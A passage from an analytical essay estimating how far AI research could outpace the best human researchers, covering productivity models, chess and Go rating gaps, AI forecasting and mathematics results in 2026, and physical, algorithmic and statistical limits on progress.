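3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write up
5. write adequately
6. profit from criticism
7. submit the paper
8. persist with the changes a journal asks for

If a person's publishing rate is proportional to the product of their chances of clearing each hurdle, modest advantages multiply. Someone 50% better at all eight would publish about 25 times as much. A product of many independent factors also tends towards a lognormal distribution, which would explain the pattern Shockley found.

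Under the hurdle model, an AI could be far more productive than people without any single astonishing ability. But only the first three hurdles are mainly about doing research. Someone 50% better at each of those three, and no better at the others, would be 3.4 times as productive, which happens to be near the 3.25 in the taste survey.

The model also has a ceiling, because no one can clear a hurdle more than 100% of the time. If the best researchers already clear each of the eight hurdles 80% of the time, an AI that always cleared all eight would be only about six times as productive per attempt. If they clear each hurdle half the time, it would be 256 times as productive. The observed distribution could look lognormal in both cases, with no visible levelling off among living researchers, because few of them are near the maximum on every hurdle at once. A smooth upper tail therefore doesn't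 rule out a nearby limit. The model doesn't cover the possibility that an AI could make more attempts, or attempt better problems than any on a human's list.

### Why output is a poor guide to skill

Papers are also a strange unit for measuring ability. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a book chapter that draws on 53 million authors and almost 90 million papers, reports that individual productivity has stayed quite stable over the past century. Scientists gained computers and all their predecessors' discoveries in that time, so a paper can't represent a fixed amount of progress. A researcher with excellent taste may write a single paper that saves everyone else years of work, and then the paper count understates the difference in skill. In other cases the count overstates the difference, because success brings resources that help a researcher publish more.

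Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues examined 229 datasets on about 625,000 people in occupations including research, sport, sales and manufacturing. They explain heavy tails in productivity through cumulative advantage, in which early success makes later success easier. For example, a well-known paper brings a scientist grants and good students, which lead to more papers. Readers of the blog post on Shockley offered the same explanation as an objection to the hurdle model, and the blogger admitted that they might be right but hoped they weren't.

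Cumulative advantage is a particular problem for the taste survey. At an AI company, the researcher with the best record may also have had the most compute and the strongest team. One researcher can owe a threefold lead to a larger share of the chips, but a company can't give everyone a larger share. If the eight respondents judged the best people partly by their achievements, they would overestimate how much a company made up entirely of such people could do with the same computing budget. A comment on the newer model adds that the top researchers set the direction for everyone else. A company of median researchers would lack that leadership, so the survey's gap may partly reflect the value of having a few good leaders. An AI company that already had the best possible human leadership could not gain that benefit again.

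Hiring also distorts estimates of how widely skill varies. Suppose that log skill follows a bell curve among all potential researchers and that a company hires only people more than two standard deviations above the average. The median hire would be 0.3 standard deviations above the bar, and the best of 1,000 hires about 2.1 above it. Log skill among the staff would have a short lower tail and a long upper one, even though the underlying distribution is symmetrical. Kokotajlo and Lifland noticed a similar pattern in salaries, which differ much less between the lowest and the median researcher than between the median and the highest. They suspected a hiring cut-off but did not have time to account for it.

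Such a cut-off would also change the many-Earths calculation, this time in their favour. The best hire would be only 1.8 of the wider population's standard deviations above the median hire, so each standard deviation would represent a larger difference in skill. The best person across a million Earths would then be about four times better than today's best, instead of 2.3 times. The newer model avoids part of this problem by defining superintelligence through a comparison between the best human and the median of a hypothetical profession in which everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained for the job. Otherwise the threshold would depend on the size and quality of each profession.

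Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite the high pay of top AI researchers as evidence of a large gap, but pay can understate or overstate it. Shockley observed that the best researchers in his day earned perhaps 50% to 100% more than the average while producing ten times as much or more, and he urged managers to exploit the difference. Companies now compete much harder for such people, and a large offer can reflect taste, but also a good record, inside knowledge of a rival's methods or what the company could lose by falling behind.

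Luck affects all these measures. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), an informal review of the research, describes large differences in performance as important but often overstated, and examines how much people differ predictably. That is the relevant question for AI, because a company can copy a skill into thousands of AI researchers but can't copy the luck of having picked the right project.

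The correction could be large. If lasting skill accounts for half of the variation in log performance and luck for the other half, a researcher whose record is 3.25 times better than the median would typically have only about 1.8 times the median skill. Starting from 25, reaching a multiplier of 1,000 would then take about six gaps of that size, and reaching a million would take about 18. This correction may be too strong, because the respondents knew their colleagues and had probably allowed for some luck already. Nobody has followed AI researchers over enough projects to say how much of the correction to apply.

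## How far machines have passed the best humans in games, forecasting and mathematics

AI researchers complete too few projects for anyone to separate skill from luck, but chess players complete thousands of scored games. Machines also overtook the best players about twenty years ago. Chess is therefore a direct test of whether the best humans in at least one field are near the limit of what is possible.

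### Chess, checkers and Go

The Elo system converts a difference in rating into an expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 64% for a lead of 100 points, 91% for 400 and 99% for 800.

Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human chess player, is rated about 2,840. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, is rated about 3,650 on a widely used list of computer ratings. Programs no longer play rated games against people, so the two scales may have drifted apart. If they still match, the gap of roughly 800 points means that Carlsen would draw two games in a hundred and lose the rest.

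Handicap games avoid the problem of separate scales. In 2016, the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's top players, 2.5–1.5 with a different handicap in each game, such as a missing pawn. In 2020, Komodo played without a knight and lost 5–1 to the grandmaster David Smerdon. Since then, special versions of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight, which would normally decide a game between masters.

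Part of that improvement came from adapting Leela to human opponents. An ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply, so when it is a knight down it rates every move as losing. Leela's developers trained the handicap versions to create positions that a fallible opponent would probably misplay. So even perfect play in the usual sense may not give the best results against humans.

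The computer scientist Kenneth Regan estimated that perfect chess would earn a rating of roughly 3,600, by comparing the size of players' errors with their ratings and extending the trend to zero errors. The best engines now exceed that on their own rating list, but comparing ratings from different scales means little. A better sign that engines are near the ceiling is that they almost always draw with each other from the normal starting position, as perfect players probably would. Organisers of engine tournaments have to impose lopsided openings to get decisive games. If engines are close to perfect, the best humans were about 800 points short of perfect play.

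In checkers, the best human was much closer to perfect. Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten games in more than forty years of serious play, and in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so no machine could have built a large lead over Tinsley.

Go has far more possible positions than either game. The size of the machines' lead in Go depends on the measure used. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1 in 2016. A year later, the company's AlphaGo Zero beat that version 100–0. But a head start of only a few stones makes up most of the difference between top professionals and the best programs. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost to the Chinese program Fine Art in 2018 despite a two-stone head start, worth roughly 20 points on a 361-point board.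 Playing each move slightly better can add up to a nearly certain win, because a game has more than a hundred moves.

Even the strongest Go programs are far from perfect. In 2023, the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading program by using a strategy that other researchers had found by searching for the program's weaknesses. Ratings measure performance against ordinary opponents, so a program can be rated far above any human and still have faults that a person can exploit.

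### Why 800 rating points are not a multiplier

An Elo gap measures how often one player beats another, not how much faster the stronger player reaches the same result. One way to convert it into a speed-up is to ask how much longer Carlsen would have to think about each move to play as well as Stockfish. Chess engines typically gain something like 50 to 100 points when their thinking time doubles, and less once they already have plenty of time. If every doubling gave Carlsen a fixed number of points, closing a gap of 800 would take this much extra time:

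| Points gained per doubling | Doublings needed | Extra thinking time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 256 times |
| 80 | 10 | About 1,000 times |
| 60 | 13.3 | About 10,000 times |
| 40 | 20 | About 1,000,000 times |

A human would need roughly 1,000 times as much thinking time to close a rating gap of about 800 points with a machine if each doubling of that time added 80 points, or 1,000,000 times as much if each doubling added 40. Nobody has measured how many points a doubling adds for humans over such a range. For a player who normally takes three minutes a move, a thousandfold increase would mean 50 hours per move, and a millionfold increase would mean nearly six years.

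A human's gain from each doubling of time probably also shrinks to nothing long before that. In that case no amount of time would be enough, as Kokotajlo and Lifland argue about Carlsen, and the multiplier would be infinite. So the chess evidence supports a large gap in skill but can't show which of the rival figures for the plateau is right.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

People sometimes treat the time AI takes to go from beginner to champion as a sign of how wide the range of human ability is. In 1956, a program at Los Alamos beat a novice at a simplified version of chess. A human last beat a leading engine under normal tournament conditions, as far as is known, in 2005, so AI took about 49 years to cross the human range in chess.

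In Go, programs crossed the top part of the human range much faster. They needed a nine-stone handicap to beat a professional in 2008 and a four-stone handicap in 2013, but none to beat Lee Sedol in 2016. In mathematics, AI systems matched the world's best school pupils at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025 (Binder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). Within about 15 months, they were solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

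These times depend on investment and computing power as well as on the task, so they are weak evidence about the limits of performance. Progress after machines passed the best humans is better evidence. If the best humans were near a limit, progress should slow as machines reach their level. Chess progress did not slow much, with engines gaining around 40 points a year since 2005 on the rough ratings above, while in checkers machines had little room left to improve.

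### Forecasting and irreducible uncertainty

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that there are few real-world tasks in which AI could leave people as far behind as it has in chess. In forecasting, much of the error comes from chance events that no intelligence could foresee, and trained people may already be close to the limit this sets on accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections.

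Their argument is also relevant to research taste, because choosing an experiment involves forecasting its result. If irreducible uncertainty limits judgement to just above the human level, better taste can't raise the multiplier very much.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has tested AI against people for two years. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which use language models to forecast. On a question that resolves yes, Metaculus gives the bots a score of 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the bots' probability and p is the professionals'. The table converts the average scores in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) into the probability that the bots typically gave to the actual outcome.

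| Season | Bots' average score | Probability given to the outcome, against professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The two teams were statistically tied in the summer. If they were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 94% of the time.

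AI took the top two places in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won the Cup before. In the spring, humans had come first and second and an AI third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. But each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on who wins. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) likens such results to exhibition matches, even though he works with a company that sells AI forecasts and he thinks AI is now close to the best humans.

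In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The comparison relies on statistical extrapolation because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The institute also notes that superforecasters are only a reference point and that AI may yet pass them.

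Narayanan and Kapoor's view explains why the bots improved so much and then seemed to stop level with the professionals. It also fits the summer's individual results, in which Wilson reports that professionals took the top four places. But the bots may only seem to have stopped because of when they were measured. Machines that are improving quickly have to draw level at some point, and only one season has passed since they nearly did.

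Other facts fit better with the view that there is plenty of room above the best humans. De Neufville notes that AI forecasters still can't read some web pages that people can, and that they are sometimes overconfident or misapply probability. Fixing these faults should make them more accurate. According to Metaculus, the bots in the spring tournament also had only 90 minutes for each question, while the professionals had three days and could discuss it. The number of professionals who beat every bot fell from nine of the ten in spring to four in summer.

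The tests so far are too small to decide between these views. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the professionals say 60% while the bots say 70%, the bots would score only about 2 points more per question on average. In spring, with 99 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the bots' average advantage ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the test could easily have missed even an advantage of ten percentage points on every question. If scores vary as much as they did then, Metaculus would need about 550 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. The tie rules out an advantage as large as the one engines have in chess, but not a smaller one that would matter to anyone who makes many decisions.

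How much uncertainty a forecaster can remove also depends on the information they have. De Neufville describes an AI forecaster that worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel, which few human forecasters would have time to do. A researcher can reduce uncertainty more directly by running a small experiment before a large one. The limit on forecasting elections therefore does not necessarily apply to forecasting experiments, although small experiments use compute too.

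Even if AI could never judge more accurately than the best people, it could still judge faster and far more often. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week, which is 80 times faster for a 40-hour week. The plateau would then depend on how many judgements a company can use before it runs out of compute to act on them.

### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

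AI has moved ahead much more visibly in mathematics, which lacks forecasting's uncertainty about outcomes. Binder ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them. AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to December 2026. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a year was four.

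Thirty-two in six months is 64 a year. There were fewer than 32 in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, so the earlier average was below 0.94 a year. The new rate is at least 68 times that average and 16 times the best single year. Binder uses a longer comparison period, starting in 1975, and finds speed-ups of 39 to 96 times for different parts of the top 300.

He also found that AI, like people before it, solved problems at about the same rate in most parts of the ranking. Explicit counterexamples settled about a fifth of the problems AI resolved, compared with a quarter of those people resolved in the previous decade. So AI did not get its results mainly by picking the most obscure problems or by searching for counterexamples to false claims.

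Progress on the hardest problems was just as quick. On 6 October, OpenAI published a proof that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are spaced, cannot lie in the outer parts of the critical strip. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), earlier proofs had ruled out only a sliver at the strip's edges, which narrows further up the strip. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the full Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros in the strip lie on its centre line.

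The best mathematicians were clearly not near the limit of what is possible, and one reason seems to be that each of them knows only part of the subject. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick he invented that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. OpenAI's model used the trick, along with two papers built on it, in its solutions to two problems that he considered as far apart as possible. A system that has read the whole literature can try every such trick on every problem, which gives it a large advantage over any person even if its ideas are no better than those of the trick's inventor.

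### Why this is not a 68-fold progress multiplier

The figure of 68 differs from a progress multiplier in several ways, so it doesn't show that AI already makes mathematics advance 68 times faster or that AI research will speed up similarly.

Nobody measured what unaided mathematicians would have achieved in 2026, so the ratio of 68 compares 2026 with the past, when a different number of people worked on each problem with different tools. The true ratio could be higher, because all earlier attempts at the problems left in 2026 had failed, or lower, because AI companies put far more effort into famous problems than mathematicians usually do.

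The count also depends on which problems people choose to track. An older AI Impacts project, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, suggested using mathematical problems as a guide to how long open theoretical problems in AI might take to solve. It cautioned that people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that have been solved, which would make past progress look faster than it was. Binder's ranking relies on counts of papers rather than on memory, which should reduce this bias. But a list of famous conjectures still leaves out the work of finding a good question, which is a large part of research taste in AI.

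Selection matters even more for the results OpenAI published in October. Leech and colleagues report that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and published work on 372. The model fully solved 63% of those, or about 6% of the problems it tried. That is impressive if any solved problem is welcome, but a project that needed one particular result would have had only about a 6% chance of getting it, assuming the result was typical of the list.

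A test by First Proof, a group of mathematicians who set research problems for AI, controls for this by fixing the list of problems in advance. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in June 2026. For First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), mathematicians submitted problems they had solved but not published, with proofs of at most 12 pages. Each AI system got one attempt per problem, and about 30 referees marked the answers without knowing who had written them. These problems are a much fairer sample of ordinary research, but because mathematicians had already solved them all, a perfect score would show only that AI can match those mathematicians.

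The multiplier holds compute roughly fixed. For the nine ordinary problems with enough data, Binder estimates an average compute cost of $110 per solution, though he calls the figures highly uncertain. One outlier, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, cost about $2.7 million. Mathematicians need hardly any compute, so they lose nothing when machines use more of it. But at an AI company, AI systems doing research run on the same chips as the experiments, so their thinking leaves less compute for experiments.

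Counting the AI's failed attempts also greatly lowers its estimated speed advantage. Leech and colleagues estimate that each OpenAI result took, on average, as much compute as about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. Binder assumes that a person would need at least one paper's worth of effort per result, which is 0.37 years of full-time research, or about 670 working hours. On these figures, the AI is about 220 times faster. But if it also spent three hours on each problem it made no progress on, it used 12,000 hours for 372 results, or 32 hours each, which makes it about 20 times faster. A complete account would raise that figure, because mathematicians also spend years on problems they never solve, and famous problems have taken far more than one paper's effort.

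Mathematics also has no slow experiments. A mathematician or an AI needs only to think and to check the result, which the proof assistant Lean can do automatically. But Binder estimates that translating a solution into a form Lean accepts costs about $940, over eight times as much as finding the solution. In AI research, a researcher often has to train a model to check an idea, which may take days or weeks and a large share of the company's chips.

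The pace can't last on the same list, because at 64 problems a year all 100 would be solved in about 19 months. Mathematicians will write about new problems, but the present rate is high partly because a new tool could suddenly solve problems that had built up over decades. AI software may have a similar backlog of untried ideas. If it does, the multiplier could be higher in the first months of automated research than the company could sustain.

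Finally, solved problems differ in how much useful progress they bring. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's results. He thinks people who understood the new ideas would find uses for them, some practical, but that takes further work. The progress multiplier counts only improvements to AI, so a company could prove hundreds of theorems without raising it.

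### Which tasks leave room for a large gap

Machines have the largest lead over the best humans where success depends on working through more possibilities than a person has time to explore. Chess and Go have far more positions than anyone can examine, and mathematics has more combinations of known methods than anyone can try. Checkers also involves no chance, but it is shallow enough that one exceptional man could play it almost perfectly. Machines can therefore gain a large lead only in tasks that have depth as well as clear rules.

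It also needs outcomes that follow from the available information. In chess, all of that information is on the board, but in forecasting some of it doesn't exist yet, which limits how much thinking harder helps. Scoring also matters, because small advantages add up over a hundred moves in Go but affect the score of a single forecast only slightly.

Fast, reliable feedback makes it easier to build a machine that outperforms the best humans. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against itself, each of which ended with a clear result. Lean checks just as definitively whether a proof is valid. Forecasting bots get feedback only after weeks or months, and a good forecast can still look bad because of bad luck.

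AI research has parts of each kind. Writing fast code is deep and easy to test, so machines could plausibly surpass the best humans at it by as much as they have in chess. Choosing large training runs is also deep, and an AI could study the records of every experiment its company has run, which no human researcher can do. But a company can afford only a few such runs a year, and their results are noisy, so an AI would get far less practice at this than AlphaGo Zero got at Go. Kokotajlo and Lifland's case for a very high plateau relies mainly on better choice of experiments, where feedback is slowest and most expensive.

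## Limits set by physics, mathematics and data

Even an AI that chose experiments perfectly would face limits that no intelligence can get around. Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computation, and statistics sets a minimum amount of data for learning some facts. Since October 2026, AI-written proofs have settled how fast a few of the most important algorithms can be. A limit close to what people already achieve would be the strongest argument for a low plateau.

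### The energy cost of computing

The best-known physical limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing a bit of information must release heat. A bit can hold 0 or 1, and resetting it removes one of those two possibilities. Thermodynamics requires this to release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most a little over 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

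Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts this into the arithmetic that AI chips perform. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses at least 8 bits, and the steps in between lose a few more. Rounding the loss to 10 bits gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips performed about 10¹³ operations per joule in early 2025, which left room for them to become about 3 million times more efficient, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. Only about two of those orders of magnitude look attainable with the present kind of chip.

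Cooling the chips doesn't help on Earth, because a refrigerator needs at least as much extra energy to pump out the heat as the colder chips save. Reversible computing might help. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it erases nothing and Landauer's limit doesn't apply. Forethought therefore treats 6.5 orders of magnitude as the room left for ordinary, irreversible chips.

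All of this concerns hardware. The multiplier is defined with hardware held roughly fixed, so the 6.5 orders of magnitude do not cap the multiplier. Chips at Landauer's limit could make AI vastly more capable without changing it. Forethought separately estimates the room for better software at about 12 orders of magnitude.

### A best program must exist

Software can't improve forever on fixed hardware. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple proof in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A given set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so on any fixed measure of performance, one of them must be the best.

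One chip with 80 gigabytes of memory holds 6.4 × 10¹¹ bits, so the number of candidates is 2 to the power of 6.4 × 10¹¹, which has about 190 billion digits. But the same proof applies to a pocket calculator, which may already have the best program it can run, so the proof is not evidence of a high ceiling. Neither is the number of candidates, because nearly all of them are useless noise. Eth and Davidson accept that progress might stop well below the hardware's limit. They expect plenty of room mostly because of comparisons with human intelligence.

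Signals take time to cross the hardware, which could in principle limit the multiplier directly, but the delay is too short to matter. At a multiplier of 1,000,000, a day of human research would take 0.086 seconds. Light in an optical fibre travels about 17,000 kilometres in that time, enough to cross a large data centre and return thousands of times. The computing that each experiment needs is a much tighter constraint.

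### How fast the basic algorithms can be

Showing that a program is close to the best possible requires a proof that no faster one exists. Computer scientists had few such proofs for important problems until AI began to produce them in 2026.

The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies and runs in every mobile phone and MRI scanner. Computing it directly for N samples takes about N² operations. James Cooley and John Tukey's fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, takes about N log N. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved that linear circuits can compute the transform in about N√(log N) operations, but not in substantially fewer. In a linear circuit, each operation forms a weighted sum of two earlier values, and only the number of operations counts.

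With 2³⁰ samples, or about a billion, and ignoring constant factors, the counts are:

| Method | Operations | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | |
| Fast Fourier transform (1965) | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | About 36 million times |
| Proved minimum (2026) | 5.9 × 10⁹ | About 5.5 times |

Cooley and Tukey had already achieved nearly all the available gain. Sixty-one years later, a far stronger researcher could find only another factor of 5.5, and engineers may never get it in practice. Andreas Maier (2026) points out in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the model omits the time spent moving data, which dominates the running time of real programs. The proof also covers only linear circuits, so a program that uses other operations or exploits special features of a signal might do better.

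Matrix multiplication matters more to AI, because neural networks spend most of their computation on it. The schoolbook method needs n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, others reached about 2.371 by 2024, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In November, OpenAI claimed to have proved that it is exactly 9/4. Its paper also gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every matrix size, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). For n = 10,000, a realistic size in a large language model, that minimum is 5 × 10⁸, against 10¹² for the schoolbook method. If the proof is correct, no algorithm can reduce the count at that size by more than a factor of 2,000.

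That is a hard limit on one component of AI software, and at 3.3 orders of magnitude it is well below the 12 that Forethought expects from software as a whole. But the theorem only limits how efficiently a computer can multiply two matrices, so AI researchers can get around it by designing networks that need fewer or smaller multiplications, or that learn more from each one.

### When experts put the limit in the wrong place

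Researchers often infer a limit from the failure of every attempt to go further. In the 3SUM problem, a program must determine whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of work had produced only minor savings. Many computer scientists therefore assumed that no algorithm could lower the exponent, and used this to argue that other problems were hard too. Their grounds for the assumption were weak. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from two years earlier in which the blogger's first reason for believing it was that many people had tried to do better, though he admitted this was not mathematical evidence.

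The assumption was false. Anthropic's Claude discovered an algorithm that Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and strengthened in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Their version solves 3SUM in n^1.9992 steps and cuts the exponent for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. Both researchers are specialists who had tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success.

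The practical gain is tiny. Ignoring constants, the new method is faster by a factor of n^0.0008, which is 1.7% for a list of a billion numbers. It would run twice as fast as the old one only on a list of about 10³⁷⁶ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Weeks later, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave another way to beat n², explained in only about five pages. It adapted a technique that other researchers published in 2010 for a different purpose. A short solution therefore seems to have been within human reach for sixteen years while experts believed there was none.

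OpenAI's model also found a method for multiplying n-digit whole numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. David Harvey, who co-discovered the earlier n log n method, called the new bound "utterly ridiculous" because mathematicians had widely believed that his was optimal, but he judged the claim plausible (*On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, 2026). In *What AI math is like* (2026), Vitalik Buterin describes most of the recent algorithmic discoveries as "galactic", meaning that they outperform existing methods only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

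Given these cases, sceptics can't conclude that no improvements exist just because good human researchers have failed to find any. But the AI's gains on these old and heavily studied problems were mostly tiny, so people who expect a very high plateau can't assume that a much better researcher will find large improvements. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of algorithms in general with similarly mixed results. On large datasets, close to half of the algorithm families had gained essentially no efficiency over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year.

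AI training software is still in the fast group, improving three- to fourfold a year, and the transformer design behind today's language models dates only from 2017. Training software probably has more room for improvement than the Fourier transform had in 1965, but no theorem establishes how much more.

### Whether hard problems cap superintelligence

Some writers have drawn a much broader conclusion from the mathematics of hard problems. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, argued that designing intelligence probably gets disproportionately harder as the intelligence increases. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could create a mind only about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as itself. Naam concluded that AI would not improve itself explosively. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief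 technology officer of Microsoft, similarly argued that people will never run out of work because some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructs the reasoning behind such claims and considers every step questionable or false. The argument is that most tasks that matter are problems whose resource requirements rise steeply with size, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Solving these brings only slightly larger rewards, which make little difference in the long run.

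Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern the worst case and an exact answer, and people seldom need either. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard hard problem, yet by 2007 researchers had a tour of 1.9 million cities at most 0.05% longer than the best possible. Theorists also ignore constant factors, though two programs whose running times grow at the same rate can differ in speed by several orders of magnitude. An AI's successors need not be less intelligent than it is, as in Naam's scenario, because it could copy its own files to get an equally intelligent one. Gwern adds that small advantages can bring large rewards. A trading firm that beats the market by 1% a year can make a fortune, and an athlete can win a race by a fraction of a second.

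The 2026 results partly support both sides. OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time any program needs to solve certain logic puzzles. Gwern had allowed for this sort of surprise, noting that hardness results can rest on unproved conjectures. However, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem. OpenAI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson notes that, for a whole family of optimisation problems, this makes finding an approximation even slightly better than the standard one as hard as finding the exact answer. Accepting an approximate answer therefore doesn't always make a problem easier, at least in the worst case.

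The most famous question of this kind is whether P equals NP: roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check can also be solved quickly. After AI systems proved a related algebraic conjecture, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he was 96% confident that P does not equal NP. If he is right, neither people nor any superintelligence will ever solve all such problems quickly.

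The multiplier is a ratio between AI and humans, so difficulty that slows both equally cancels out. The table shows the largest problem that extra work would make solvable, assuming that the work needed grows in a fixed way with the problem's size n.

| Work needed | With 1,000 times the work | With 1,000,000 times the work |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 32 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
| n³ | 10 times larger | 100 times larger |
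| 2ⁿ | 10 units larger | 20 units larger |

In the bottom row, a million times more work makes almost no difference to what is possible. But an AI that works a million times faster still solves any given problem a million times sooner, so its multiplier is 1,000,000 in every row. Naam's argument is about how far AI can go, and even if he were right, the level at which the multiplier plateaus would hardly change.

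Hardness could still lower the multiplier by limiting research taste. Experiment compute is fixed, so beyond a certain point AI has to use its extra thinking to choose better experiments. Suppose that finding a better experiment is like searching through every combination of n yes-or-no decisions. A million times more thought would then cover only 20 more decisions, and the experiments it found might be hardly better than those a person would choose. Gwern's reply applies here too, because good researchers don't search blindly. Go players face a search of this kind, and AlphaGo surpassed them by learning which moves were worth considering. The cap can't be calculated from the theory alone in either case. Gwern concludes that deriving one would require a detailed model linking algorithms to abilities and abilities to results, and neither Naam nor Myhrvold offers such a model.

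### How much data a learner needs

Statistics sets firmer limits. Measuring a nearly fair coin's chance of landing heads to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01², or 9,600, tosses. Making the estimate ten times more precise takes a hundred times as many tosses. A superintelligence that saw the same tosses and knew nothing else about the coin could hardly make a better estimate.

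It may need far fewer tosses if it already knows something about the coin. If it knows that the chance of heads is either 40% or 60%, about 65 tosses are enough to tell which with 95% confidence. If it finds the factory's record of how the coin was weighted, it needs none.

Other errors remain no matter how much anyone learns. A person who knows that the chance of heads is exactly 60% will still guess wrong on 40% of tosses. Statisticians call this irreducible error, although better information can reduce it here, as it can in forecasting. Data from a camera that tracked the coin as it left the thumb might allow much better predictions.

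Language models have a similar floor. Developers train them to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and measure their loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the results with a formula now named after their largest, Chinchilla:

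L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The second and third terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving only E. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion adjustable values and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94.

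A model with a loss of 1.94 is a long way from the floor of 1.69 in terms of compute, though the two numbers look close. Halving both of the shrinking terms would take 7.7 times as many adjustable values and 12 times as much data, which together require about 91 times the compute. Software that halved A and B would therefore add nearly two orders of magnitude of effective compute, but would lower the loss only from 1.94 to 1.81. Even Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude would halve the gap only about six times, leaving the loss just above the floor.

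So E limits how well a model can predict a particular kind of text, but it doesn't limit how much software can reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss. E is also an imprecise estimate rather than a physical constant. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the same data in 2024 and estimated E at 1.82, which is 0.13 above the original estimate. That difference is about half the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the original estimate of E.

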